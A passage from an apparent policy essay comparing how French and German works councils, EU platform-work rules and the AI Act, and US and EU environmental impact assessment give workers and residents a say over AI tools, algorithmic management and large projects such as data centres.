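A year later, a council in Paris lost a case over Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, after trying to force a consultation by appointing an expert. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* gives the court's two reasons. First, the employer was running a four-month trial with volunteers and had not yet decided on a real deployment. Second, the assistant was not meant for any specific task or post, and the council's fears of deskilling, job losses and more intense work were hypothetical. The judge added that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to health and safety.

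The council may have chosen the wrong legal ground. It argued that Copilot was a major change affecting health, safety or working conditions, whereas the France Télévisions judge had required much less for the introduction of a new technology. Solidaires advises councils that they can rely on the new-technology ground without proving such effects. CMS doubts that this ground would have helped the council, because it believes even a new technology requires consultation only if it has foreseeable effects on work or workers. The two Paris orders, issued five months apart, are not easy to reconcile on this point, although the limited, voluntary trial would explain the difference in outcome.

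Waiting for a trial's results is risky for a council. Solidaires warns that once the tool is in place, an employer may refuse to pay for an expert by arguing that the tool has already been introduced. One compromise would be to inform the council before the trial and consult it on the results afterwards. Some recent collective agreements already provide for informing the council before a test phase, according to CMS, which recommends this to employers as a way to avoid early demands for consultation.

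### What the councils could prove

The full orders in the CS Group and France Télévisions cases show how little the councils knew about the software. Neither order cites an independent test of it. The judges worked from minutes, internal presentations, screenshots and contracts. In the CS Group case, the material from outside the company was largely a vendor's web pages on one side and a vendor's email on the other. The web pages promoted what the AI could do, while the email described only a short list of ordinary functions.

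Management's own statements about the tool were more useful to the council. France Télévisions had written that MedIAGen would "optimise processes and operational efficiency", that users could create assistants to automate everyday tasks, and that they had to take a training course before they could log in. The judge relied on all of this when she rejected the claim that the platform was a neutral gateway. A council would therefore have a much weaker case about an identical tool if its employer had promised nothing in writing and had told it that use was optional.

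The France Télévisions council asked the judge to order the company to provide documents on the aims, timetable and budget of both projects, their effects on workload and jobs, the vendor contracts and the environmental impact. It also asked for the tools' functions and limits, the criteria behind automated decisions, and the measures that would keep the answers reliable and a human in control. These requests cover most of what participants asked about in the mock referendum on an employment algorithm and a wristband. Like the participants, the council did not ask which alternatives the company had considered.

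The judge refused the whole list. For Raiponse there was no duty to consult, and for MedIAGen the request was premature, because a council can demand missing information only once a consultation has begun. But a council must show that a tool may affect work to open a consultation, and it may need the missing documents to show this. French judges have mostly avoided this circularity by accepting potential effects as sufficient, which employers' lawyers object to.

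### Employers' objections

Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, argues in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* that a council need not prove actual harm, but that a judge should have objective evidence of a foreseeable risk before ordering a consultation. He argues that the expert's study comes too late to justify a consultation that the council opened without such evidence. In his view, the judge in the MedIAGen case acted on mere suspicion, because she admitted that the effects were not precisely known. He adds that hundreds of employees had been using the platform for months before the council complained, long enough to identify any effects.

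Loiseau also objects that suspending a tool people already use is expensive. He thinks a judge should do it only if the company can still take the works council's opinion into account and change something. Otherwise, he argues, the courts would punish employers who, when the effects of AI were still hard to determine, reasonably believed they had no duty to consult.

The point about the 800 users has some force, since a council could have asked a few dozen of them what had changed in their work, and a page of their answers would have been better evidence than a slide about efficiency. But it is harder to accept that the council should bear the burden of proof while the employer holds the contracts, the usage data and the plans. The employer can also largely avoid the disruption of a late suspension by consulting earlier. If France Télévisions had consulted in early 2024, before anyone used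 MedIAGen, there would have been no tool in use to suspend. The judge also allowed for honest doubt. She refused the council's claim for €10,000 in damages partly because the company had informed the council and believed that no consultation was required.

Some councils now look for other ways to be consulted. Despax recommends citing AI's environmental effects when an employer denies that a tool changes working conditions. That may be optimistic, because Article L. 2312-8 ties the environmental duty to measures on which the employer must consult anyway. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that the CFE-CGC union at RATP, the Paris transport operator, filed a formal alert on 30 September 2026 over what it regards as a failure to consult elected representatives about AI.

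### An opinion that does not bind

The council's opinion is only advisory. Ogletree Deakins points out that an employer can deploy the tool even if the council has rejected it, so a French council lacks the co-determination rights that German works councils have. Once CS Group has consulted properly, it can introduce Napta and Cornerstone Skills as planned.

The financial sanctions are modest too. In the MetLife case, the council asked for €50,000 a day, but the Nanterre court set a penalty of €1,000 a day per violation for 90 days and awarded €5,000 in damages. For MedIAGen, the Paris judge set a penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months. Obstructing a works council is also a criminal offence, with a fine of €7,500. Solidaires concedes that such sums often mean little to a large company. The employer mainly loses time, and the union's guide openly recommends appointing an expert partly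 for that reason.

Whether the council can turn the delay into changes depends on the employer's reply, and the Code requires only that the reply give reasons. The works council of France 3, the regional network of France Télévisions, went through this stage in 2026 with Overdrive, a system that automates work in television control rooms. After management replied to its opinion, the council passed a further resolution by 24 votes to none (CSE F3, 2026). It was still asking for a formal way to handle employees' warnings, guaranteed staffing during the rollout, and regular crisis drills for the smaller teams that would have to run a broadcast when something went wrong.

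## German works councils and the right to an expert

If the call centre that plans to score its workers' calls were in Germany, its works council could refuse to agree to the tool. The company would then have to wait until the two sides agreed or a panel with an independent chair decided for them. A French council, by contrast, can delay a launch only until the employer has consulted it. The German council could also have an expert examine the tool at the employer's expense. The rights to information and to an expert cover any use of AI, but the right to refuse depends mainly on whether a tool can monitor employees.

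### Information at the planning stage

These rights come from the Works Constitution Act, which governs works councils in private companies. In the official English translation, section 90 requires the employer to inform the council "in due time" of plans for working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and to give it the necessary documents. The employer must then consult the council early enough for its suggestions and objections to influence the plans. A call centre that had already signed a three-year contract with the vendor would struggle to show that it had consulted the council early enough.

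Section 90 does not list what the documents must contain, but section 80(2) gives the council further rights to information. The employer must give the council comprehensive information in good time, and the council can demand any document it needs for its duties, which include checking that the employer obeys the laws that protect employees. Where necessary, the employer must also make knowledgeable staff available to answer the council's questions. At the call centre, the council could ask to question the manager who is setting up the tool. A German council only has to connect its request to one of its duties, whereas French councils sometimes need the missing documents to prove that they have a right to be consulted at all.

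The Act protects business secrets mainly by limiting what people who see them may do with them. Section 79 forbids council members to divulge trade secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential, and section 80(4) puts the council's experts under the same duty. Section 106 lets a company withhold documents that would put trade secrets at risk from its finance committee, a separate body that discusses the company's economic affairs. Section 80 has no such exception, so the council may learn more than it can pass on to the workforce. However, the employer cannot hand over a vendor's test results if it never received them.

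### The expert

Until 17 June 2021, a works council could call in an outside expert only as far as its duties required one, according to the German text of section 80 published by Haufe. An employer could therefore argue that the council did not need any help. The legislature then added a sentence under which the law treats an expert as necessary if the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI to do its job.

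*Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* (Zöllner, 2024) describes the works council's need for an expert as an irrebuttable presumption. An employer cannot rebut it by proving that the tool is simple or that a council member has a degree in computer science. A German council pays nothing for the expert, whereas a French council has to pay 20% of the cost of an expert on new technology.

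The council still needs an agreement with the employer before the expert starts work, normally on who the expert is, what they will examine and how much they will charge. If the employer objects to the fee, the council may have to go to the labour court. The presumption applies only to AI, which gives the employer a reason to call a product ordinary software.

Staff of public authorities elect staff councils under separate laws, which appear to give them a weaker position. The federal law contains no rules on AI, and Zöllner notes that some observers want the legislature to amend it for this reason. He questions whether the lack of AI rules leaves public employees with fewer rights.

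### Agreeing to a tool, or refusing it

Section 87(1) no. 6 gives the council co-determination when an employer introduces or uses technology "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) explains that, despite the word "designed", the rule covers any tool objectively capable of monitoring employees, so an employer who promises never to look at the data still needs the council's agreement. A tool that scores every worker out of 100 clearly qualifies. If the scores affect bonuses, the council has further rights, because section 87 also covers the principles of pay and the setting of bonus rates.

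If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. The employer and the council each appoint the same number of members and together choose an independent chair. If they can't agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they resume discussion and vote again with the chair. The committee must consider the interests of both the business and the employees. Its decision takes the place of an agreement, and the employer pays the costs of the procedure. Either side has two weeks to challenge the decision in court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

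Co-determination therefore gives the council a veto only until the committee decides. The committee could approve the scoring tool over the council's objections, perhaps on condition that managers see only team averages and that scores do not affect bonuses. In the meantime, the company may not use the tool, and a labour court can order it to stop if it does. This gives the council much more bargaining power than the works council at CS Group in France, which could only delay its employer's programs.

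An agreement also gives employees more protection than a reasoned reply. Under section 77, a works agreement binds the employer directly, and employees cannot waive their rights under it unless the council consents. Either side can normally end it with three months' notice, but its terms on matters that the conciliation committee could decide continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them. If the call centre had agreed to keep scores out of bonus decisions, a new manager could not drop the rule on their own.

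*Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, warns employers that these rights can significantly affect project timelines and deployment strategies. But Section 87 does not cover the tool's cost to the company or its effect on customers. A council can use its power over monitoring to bargain about these things informally, and the company may accept because it wants to launch. The customers whose voices the tool processes have no part in the negotiation.

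### Where co-determination ends

A case about ChatGPT showed the limits. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), a medical technology manufacturer let its employees use ChatGPT and similar tools for work through private accounts and at their own expense. The company published guidelines for using them. Its works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary injunction that would ban the tools and stop the company from providing the information on its intranet. The court refused on 16 January 2024. Schulke and Papke's *Germany* describes this as the first decision on the issue.

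The court considered two parts of section 87, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains. No. 1 covers the rules of the establishment and the conduct of employees in it. German courts apply this to how people behave at the workplace, but not to instructions about how to do their work, and the court treated the guidelines as instructions of this kind. The council's argument under No. 6, on monitoring, also failed. The company had not installed ChatGPT on its systems. Employees opened it in a web browser, and although the provider could record what they typed, the company had no access to those records.

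The court was probably right on the wording of the monitoring rule, but the result is odd because an employer that wants to avoid the works council has some reason to choose the arrangement that offers its staff less protection. Staff who use private accounts pay for the tool themselves, and the company has less control over what happens to the data they enter. If the company bought a licence, it could set better conditions, but administrators might then be able to see who used the tool and how often, and the council would gain a right to refuse it. Orrick gives AI installed on company devices as an example of when co-determination would apply.

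The council kept its right to information and consultation under section 90, but that section does not provide for disputes to go to the conciliation committee. Section 91 does, but only where a change places a special burden on employees and obviously contradicts established findings about how to design work for human beings. That would be difficult to show for a chatbot that nobody has to use.

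Under French law, by contrast, the Paris Court of Appeal suspended general chatbots because they were new to the company, whether or not they could monitor anyone. A French council may therefore be able to delay a tool that a German council has no power to refuse. The Hamburg decision was a first-instance ruling in urgent proceedings, so a higher court could still disagree.

A more recent case limits what a conciliation committee can decide. A company that plans a major reorganisation must negotiate with the council over the changes and over compensation for employees who are left worse off. *Klare Grenzen für die Schlichtung bei KI- und Digitalisierungs-Umbau im Betrieb* (Albrecht, 2026) reports a ruling by the Cologne Regional Labour Court that a committee set up for an AI-driven reorganisation cannot also decide on the introduction and use of the AI systems if one side objects. A council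 that wants a binding decision on the systems would presumably have to start a separate procedure under section 87, where it would face the monitoring test again.

German employers have proposed restricting and speeding up works council participation in certain cases so that companies can act more freely in crises and reorganisations, according to *Arbeitgeber* (2026), a September report by the news agency dpa-AFX. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that in December employers and trade unions agreed on a joint position on the economic opportunities of AI, but not on the role of co-determination.

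### How often councils use their rights

The best figures on what happens in practice come from a telephone survey by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, described in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026). Interviewers spoke to managers at 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all with works councils. They also spoke to works council members, mostly chairs, at 224 of these companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025.

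| Answers from works councils | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Management gave enough information to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Sufficient training was available | 42% | 57% |
| The council had used its statutory right to an expert on AI | 16% | 17% |
| Management and council disagreed over what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
| The council had taken no steps to build expertise in AI | 70% | 51% |
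| Companies with a specific agreement on AI | 4 | 31 |

In 2025, 53% of the councils took part in introducing new technologies, but management had consulted only 35% of the councils during planning. Section 90 is meant to secure their influence at the planning stage, when, as Krzywdzinski and Wotschack note, companies make the key design decisions. The question covered new technologies in general, so it does not measure how often employers broke the law on AI. Still, 35% is low, given that all the companies had a works council with statutory rights. About half the councils reported no involvement in planning, introducing or overseeing technology. According to Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, councils in these companies have to fight repeatedly for rights the law already guarantees.

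Most surprisingly, few councils use the right to an expert, even though the employer pays and most councils say they lack enough information. In the councils' view, access to outside advice also worsened between the two surveys. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack cannot fully explain this. They suggest that councils increasingly need specialists in particular applications, whom they struggle to find, while general advice has become less useful. The growing disagreement over the definition of AI may also play a part, because the employer has to pay only if the tool counts as AI. Some councils probably manage without the statutory right, since 26% said they had used external consultants to build up their knowledge.

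Conflicts also arise over pilot projects, as they do in France. Where management does not regularly involve the council, the two sides typically argue about how long the trial should last, whether to bring in outside experts, and how the company will monitor performance and handle data. Trials are not always a formality. In 2025, 40 companies reported abandoning an AI application in IT after a pilot, and 21 reported doing so in human resources.

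Agreements on AI rose from 4 to 31, but still only about one in eight of the councils interviewed had one. The rise is unlikely to be due to different companies answering in the second year, because among the 160 companies surveyed both times the number rose from 2 to 12. The technology industry is preparing for more agreements. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), published by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, is a guide to drafting them.

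The survey favoured companies with more than 250 employees and industries where AI is likely to be useful, and it left out firms with fewer than 50 employees. It also doesn't cover workplaces without a works council, where none of these rights apply. German employees overall are therefore probably worse off than the table suggests.

### Changing a system through consultation

A legal right to take part does not prove that taking part improves a system. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested whether it does, through a laboratory experiment for the OECD with workers at three German manufacturing firms. Algorithmic management means using software for tasks that managers would otherwise do, such as assigning work or assessing performance. The experiment simulated such a system, which could be altered in ways that affected both productivity and job quality.

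Workers, managers and works council representatives then consulted each other about the design. Milanez found that such consultations can lead to agreement on a design that those involved believe keeps the productivity gains for the firm and makes the jobs better. The setting allowed them to discuss specific changes to a system before anyone had to work under it. Similarly, a participant in the Delft study wanted developers to demonstrate a system early to the people it would affect.

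The experiment shows that the parties can find a design they all consider better, but not that the design would raise output or reduce stress over a year of real work. Agreement may also come more easily in a simulation, where nobody's bonus is at stake. All three firms were manufacturers in a country where works councils have considerable power, and managers might listen less to a council that can only give an opinion. Milanez calls for research with more participants and in other industries and countries.

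Supporters of consultation have already overstated the result. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) write that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality in the three firms, but they don't mention that this was the participants' own assessment of a simulated system.

Most evidence from real companies comes from case studies of large technology firms. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils at three German information and communications companies tried to influence how AI tools are adopted and used. At Deutsche Telekom, the group works council and management have negotiated a series of agreements on digital technology since 2016, including rules for introducing AI. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* presents the company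 as an example of how bargaining can benefit both sides, but attributes this partly to Germany's strong data protection and participation rights. Deutsche Telekom is also hardly typical, as a former state monopoly with a powerful works council, and a call centre with 300 workers could not easily copy its procedures.

### What platforms must tell their workers

German law gives works councils strong rights but does not specify in much detail what an employer must disclose about an algorithm. Article 9 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, contains the fullest list in EU law of what digital labour platforms must tell workers about the algorithms that manage them. These platforms include apps that assign deliveries or taxi rides.

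For systems that monitor people, the platform must disclose:

- that it uses such a system or is introducing one
- the types of data and actions that the system monitors, including ratings by customers
- the aim of the monitoring and how the system carries it out
- who receives the personal data

For systems that make or support decisions, it must disclose:

- that it uses such a system or is introducing one
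- the types of decisions involved
- the types of data and the main parameters that the system takes into account
- the relative importance of those parameters, including how a person's data or behaviour influences the decisions
- the grounds for decisions to suspend or close an account, to refuse payment or to do something similarly harmful

The amount of detail and the timing depend on who receives the information.

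| Recipient | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| People who work through the platform | Concise, on the systems that directly affect them; full details on request | By the first working day, before changes that affect their work, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | Comprehensive and detailed, on all relevant systems | Before the platform uses a system, before such changes, and on request |
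| Applicants | Concise, on the systems used in recruitment | Before the selection procedure starts |

This division fits the interviews about holiday lets in Delft, where a list of weights satisfied almost nobody. A courier who wants to know why she gets fewer jobs may have little use for a full table of parameters, but her representatives can do more with it. If the table shows that refusing a delivery lowers a courier's ranking much more than arriving late, they can argue before the system starts that the app pushes people to accept jobs in dangerous weather.

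However, the list in Article 9 does not require the platform to disclose how often the system makes mistakes, what other designs the platform considered, or what the system costs. Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives, but that evidence comes after the launch. Someone who wants to oppose a system before it starts will therefore learn how it is supposed to work, but very little about how well it works in practice.

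Article 13 adds consultation on decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems or to change their use substantially. Because it expressly covers the introduction of these systems, a platform cannot avoid consultation by arguing that a new system is not a substantial change, as an employer can under the EU's general directive of 2002. The representatives may choose an expert to help them examine the matter and form an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country concerned must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate, but a smaller platform does not have to.

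The right to be consulted under Article 13 covers only people with an employment relationship. A genuinely self-employed courier receives the information in Article 9 but does not have this right. The representatives of employed workers cannot refuse a system either, because the directive gives them no right of co-determination.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, and workers generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company, so a courier in a country that has missed the deadline may have to wait for a national law before demanding the list from a platform.

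### Rules for ordinary workplaces

None of this helps the call-centre workers, because their employer is not a platform. Automated management is common in ordinary workplaces too. CEPS (2025), a Brussels research institute, cites a European Commission survey in which one in four EU workers had their schedules set automatically and one in five had their tasks assigned that way. Aloisi and De Stefano report a more recent survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies, in which 42% used AI or algorithmic management.

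The EU's AI Act classes AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, which would probably include the scoring tool. Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The employer only has to tell them that they will be subject to the system, so the call centre's email, which gave the name of a tool and a date, would come close to satisfying this duty.

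Under Recital 92, the AI Act leaves existing duties to inform and consult workers in place. The notice required by Article 26(7) is therefore a minimum for workplaces where stronger rules do not apply. In Germany, it may also support a request for more information. *Betriebsratsrechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (2025), a presentation from the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut, a labour law institute with trade union links, treats Article 26(7) as one of the employee protection rules that a works council must monitor. The council can therefore use section 80(2) of the Works Constitution Act to request the documents it needs to check the employer's compliance.

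The European Commission plans to go further with a Quality Jobs Act that would include a chapter on algorithmic management. It opened the second phase of its consultation in July 2026. On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December. Adoption would produce only a proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate.

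The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to give workers in every sector a right to know which systems their employer uses, what data and criteria shape important decisions, and how the systems affect working conditions. Employers would have to assess the risks before introducing a system and suspend it if it proved harmful. They would also remain responsible for software they bought, which would make it harder to blame the vendor for missing information.

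They argue that these rights are not enough without collective bargaining over the introduction and design of a system, since workers who hear about it shortly before installation have no real influence. The German survey partly supports this. Works councils there have the right to be consulted during planning, to use an expert and, for many tools, to refuse, yet only about a third said management had consulted them then. A new EU right to information would probably have even less effect in workplaces where nobody has the time, money or legal power to enforce it.

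## Environmental impact assessment

In many countries, people who live near a planned road, mine or data centre can read an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of the project's likely effects, and comment on it before an authority approves the project. The United States passed the first national law requiring EIAs, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in 1969, and the EU followed in 1985. More recently, governments have adapted EIAs to assess algorithms.

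### From screening to decision

NEPA binds only federal agencies, and it applies when they plan to build, fund or approve a project. A data centre on private land that needs only a county's permission therefore normally falls outside it. If a project could significantly affect the environment, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement. The statement must address the significant effects and "identify feasible alternatives that could mitigate those effects", as Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a 2025 opinion reproduced in Rieders Travis' *ADMINISTRATIVE LAW-NEPA-DEFERENCE TO ADMINISTRATION*.

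In the early 1980s, a company wanted to open a ski resort on a mountain in a national forest in Washington State, and the US Forest Service had to assess the plan before it could issue a permit. Under the regulations that governed federal assessments from 1978 until 2025, an agency went through six stages:

1. Screening. The agency decides how much study a project needs. It exempts routine actions, writes a short assessment where the effects are unclear, and prepares a full statement where they are likely to be significant. The Government Accountability Office, in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), passed on an official estimate that about 95% of federal decisions were exempt and fewer than 1% required a full statement.
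2. Scoping. The agency publishes a notice of intent and asks which effects and alternatives it should study.
3. Draft statement. The agency publishes its analysis while it can still change the plan.
4. Public comment. Anyone can respond, and for a draft statement they had at least 45 days.
5. Answers to comments. The final statement has to respond to substantive comments, by changing the analysis or by explaining why the agency has not changed it.
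6. Decision. At least 30 days later, the agency publishes a record that explains its choice, lists the alternatives it considered and states which measures it has adopted to reduce the harm.

### The parts that people can challenge

An agency begins by stating the purpose and need for the project. Objectors often challenge this statement first, because a narrow purpose rules out other options. For example, several mountains might count as alternatives if the purpose is to give people more places to ski, but not if it is to build a ski resort on one particular mountain.

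The 1978 regulations called the alternatives the heart of the environmental impact statement. NEPA itself requires an agency to consider a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, and the agency must also consider taking no action. The Forest Service compared resorts of several sizes with no resort at all. Neither the participants in the mock referendum nor the works council at France Télévisions asked about alternatives. Under NEPA, the agency must address them even if nobody asks.

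To compare a project with no action, the agency needs a baseline, a description of the environment as it is now. For the ski resort, this included the deer that wintered in the valley. A local biologist can dispute a figure for the deer without knowing anything about ski lifts.

A project's cumulative effects are its effects combined with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects. Ten data centres might each take a tolerable amount of water from a river that cannot supply all ten. The regulations also required agencies to disclose gaps in their information, and to fill any gap that mattered to the choice between alternatives if the cost was not exorbitant. Since Congress amended the Act in 2023, an agency need not do new research unless the results are essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and time are reasonable.

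Mitigation means measures to reduce the harm, such as closing a road in winter so that deer can feed. An objector can ask whether a measure works, who will pay for it, and whether anyone has to carry it out.

### Uninformed and unwise decisions

Opponents of the ski resort sued the Forest Service. An appeals court ruled for them, partly because the agency had no complete plan for protecting the deer and had not analysed the worst case. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1989. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, the justices required neither a finished plan for reducing the harm nor a study of the worst case.

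The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) also held that NEPA prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" agency action. Once the Forest Service had properly disclosed the danger to the deer, the Act would have let it approve the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, though other laws might have forbidden this. American objectors, like French works councils, can therefore delay a plan but not veto it.

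The ruling on mitigation had a practical basis, because much of the harm would have occurred outside the national forest, where state and county governments could prevent it and the Forest Service could not. But the ruling also lets an agency describe mitigation measures that nobody has promised to take. A data centre in England later lost its approval because of a similar gap between the measures described and the measures promised.

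The procedure's value to objectors depends on how closely courts check the statement. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to check less closely. A federal board had produced a statement of more than 3,600 pages on a new 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court held that the board should also have studied the effects of more drilling at one end of the line and more refining at the other. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Supreme Court disagreed 8–0, because those projects were separate from the railway in time and place. The Court also held that the appeals court had failed to give the board the "substantial deference" that NEPA requires.

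The five justices in the majority went further than the other three. They wanted courts to defer to agencies on the scope and content of a statement, and they described NEPA as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, also urged agencies to write shorter statements and criticised courts for micromanaging agencies.

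Lawyers disagree about how new this is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. An article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, points out that the Supreme Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger before this case either. In its view, the new part is how firmly the Court rejected lower courts' stricter practice.

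For residents, the ruling on remedies may matter most. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court that finds a violation and sends the statement back for more analysis does not always have to set aside the approval. If the approval stands, the company can keep building while the agency completes the analysis. Similarly, Haringey's residents won their case about council tax relief but got no new consultation.

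### The end of the government-wide rules

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued the 1978 regulations. In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to propose withdrawing them, and the withdrawal took effect on 11 April. Each agency now follows the Act and its own procedures, which many agencies rewrote that summer.

The Act still guarantees the public one opportunity to comment, through a notice of intent that must ask for comments on alternatives, impacts and relevant studies. The agency must also consult other federal agencies with relevant expertise and make the statement public. But the general duties to publish a draft for public comment and respond to those comments came from the regulations. Under procedures the departments of the Interior, Agriculture and Energy issued in mid-2025, officials can choose whether to invite comments on a draft.

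As a result, people may have to comment before the study exists. They can ask the Forest Service to count the deer, but they may not see the count until the agency has finished. Under the English standard for consultation, they would be commenting at a formative stage but without the information they need to respond intelligently. An agency that ignores a serious comment can still lose in court, since general administrative law forbids arbitrary decisions, but that risk is lower after *Seven County*.

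### Length, litigation and effects on decisions

Even the full procedure gave people a great deal to read. *Length of Environmental Impact Statements* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2020) found that final statements published from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. Drafts averaged 575 pages, so a resident who used the whole 45-day comment period would have had to read about 13 pages a day, in addition to writing a comment. The regulations required plain language, but a draft of that length would still be hard to get through after work.

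In 2023 Congress limited the main text of an environmental impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. Appendices don't count, so an agency can comply by moving its tables and models into them. The shorter text may help most readers, but an expert who wants to check an estimate will still need the appendices.

The process has also been slow. In *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines* (2020), the same White House body examined 1,276 statements and found that agencies took an average of 4.5 years from the notice of intent to the decision. The median was 3.5 years. Congress has since set a two-year limit for the statement, which agencies can extend.

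Estimates of how often people sue vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) estimated that only about one in 450 federal decisions under the Act ended up in court, but most of those decisions were routine exemptions that few people would challenge. *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) looked only at large projects with full environmental impact statements and found that opponents had sued over 28% of the energy projects. Solar farms had the highest rate, at nearly two-thirds, so the one-in-450 figure understates the risk for a large solar farm.

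There is less evidence on whether this process changes decisions. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, compared oil and gas projects proposed in the Mountain West with the versions agencies approved, and found that the approved versions generally did less harm. That is encouraging, but public comments were only one possible cause. Officials might have demanded the same changes anyway, and companies may ask for more than they expect to get.

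The forecasts themselves deserve some suspicion. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) checked 239 predictions from 29 impact statements against what had happened. Fewer than a third were clearly accurate. Few were outright wrong, but many were too vague to test. The study is old, but campaigners in Buckinghamshire also complained about vagueness.

### Delay and organised objectors

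Critics say that the procedure is now used to block projects. According to the Cato Institute's article, lower courts enforced NEPA's procedural duties so strictly that they turned it into a substantive law that often ended projects. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction* says that NEPA delays and litigation held up production at the Kensington gold mine in Alaska for 17 years.

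*Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, covers 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. On average, a case ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review. Agencies won about 80% of the time. Non-governmental organisations brought 72% of the cases, and ten of them brought 35%. A group that loses in court may still stop the project if investors give up while they wait, and it may not represent the people who live nearby.

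Some of the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Two lawyers who had represented a mining association in *Seven County* helped write the Bloomberg Law article. The Kensington mine dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 2009 was about Clean Water Act permits, so a weaker NEPA would not have prevented it. Ruple and colleagues (2022) studied more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions and traced much of the delay to small budgets, staff turnover, applicants who were slow to supply information, and the requirements of other laws.

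Residents need organised groups because they can rarely audit an energy model themselves, and NEPA provides no funding for anyone to do it for them. The complaint about these groups overlooks that need. A German works council, by contrast, can have an employer pay for an expert on AI. Environmental organisations do much of the work that people in the Delft interviews wanted a third party to do, but they choose their own cases, so a village with a problem that attracts little attention may get no help.

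Still, an average of 4.5 years is hard to defend, and it is odd for a law meant to protect the environment to delay solar farms. Deadlines and better-staffed agencies would solve much of the problem. Ending public comment on drafts saves perhaps two months, but it takes away outsiders' chance to find mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

### European law and open options

European law covers timing in more detail. The Aarhus Convention is a 1998 UN treaty whose parties include the EU and the United Kingdom but not the United States. Article 6 requires early participation, "when all options are open and effective public participation can take place". The EU's EIA Directive contains nearly the same wording and gives the public concerned at least 30 days to comment on the developer's report.

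| Question | NEPA since 2025 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Effects and feasible alternatives, including no action | Effects, mitigation, the alternatives the developer studied, and a non-technical summary |
| Timing | Comments at the notice of intent; comments on a draft often optional | Comments while all options are open, with at least 30 days for the report |
| Recipients | The public | The public concerned and environmental authorities |
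| Expert help | No funding for objectors | Competent experts must prepare the report, but objectors get no funding |
| Reply | No general duty to answer public comments | The authority publishes its reasons and how it dealt with the comments |
| Power to stop | Courts can set aside an approval, but defer to the agency | Courts can review an approval on substantive and procedural grounds |

The promise of open options applies only to the authority, which can still refuse the project or attach conditions. The developer may already have bought the land and designed the buildings. The directive also requires a developer to describe only the reasonable alternatives it studied. A developer that never considered another cooling system therefore has less to disclose than a US agency, which has to look for feasible alternatives itself.

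These duties apply only if a project needs an assessment. The directive lists projects that always need one, such as large power stations and motorways. For many others, the authority screens each case to decide whether significant effects are likely. England kept this system when the UK left the EU, and officials there have often had to screen data centres for AI and cloud computing.

### The Iver data centre

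The developer Greystoke Land wanted to build a very large data centre near Iver, a Buckinghamshire village just west of London. The site, a former quarry and landfill between the M25 motorway and the River Colne, was in the Green Belt, where planning policy restricts building. Buckinghamshire Council refused the first plan in September 2022, and a minister dismissed Greystoke's appeal in October 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed*.

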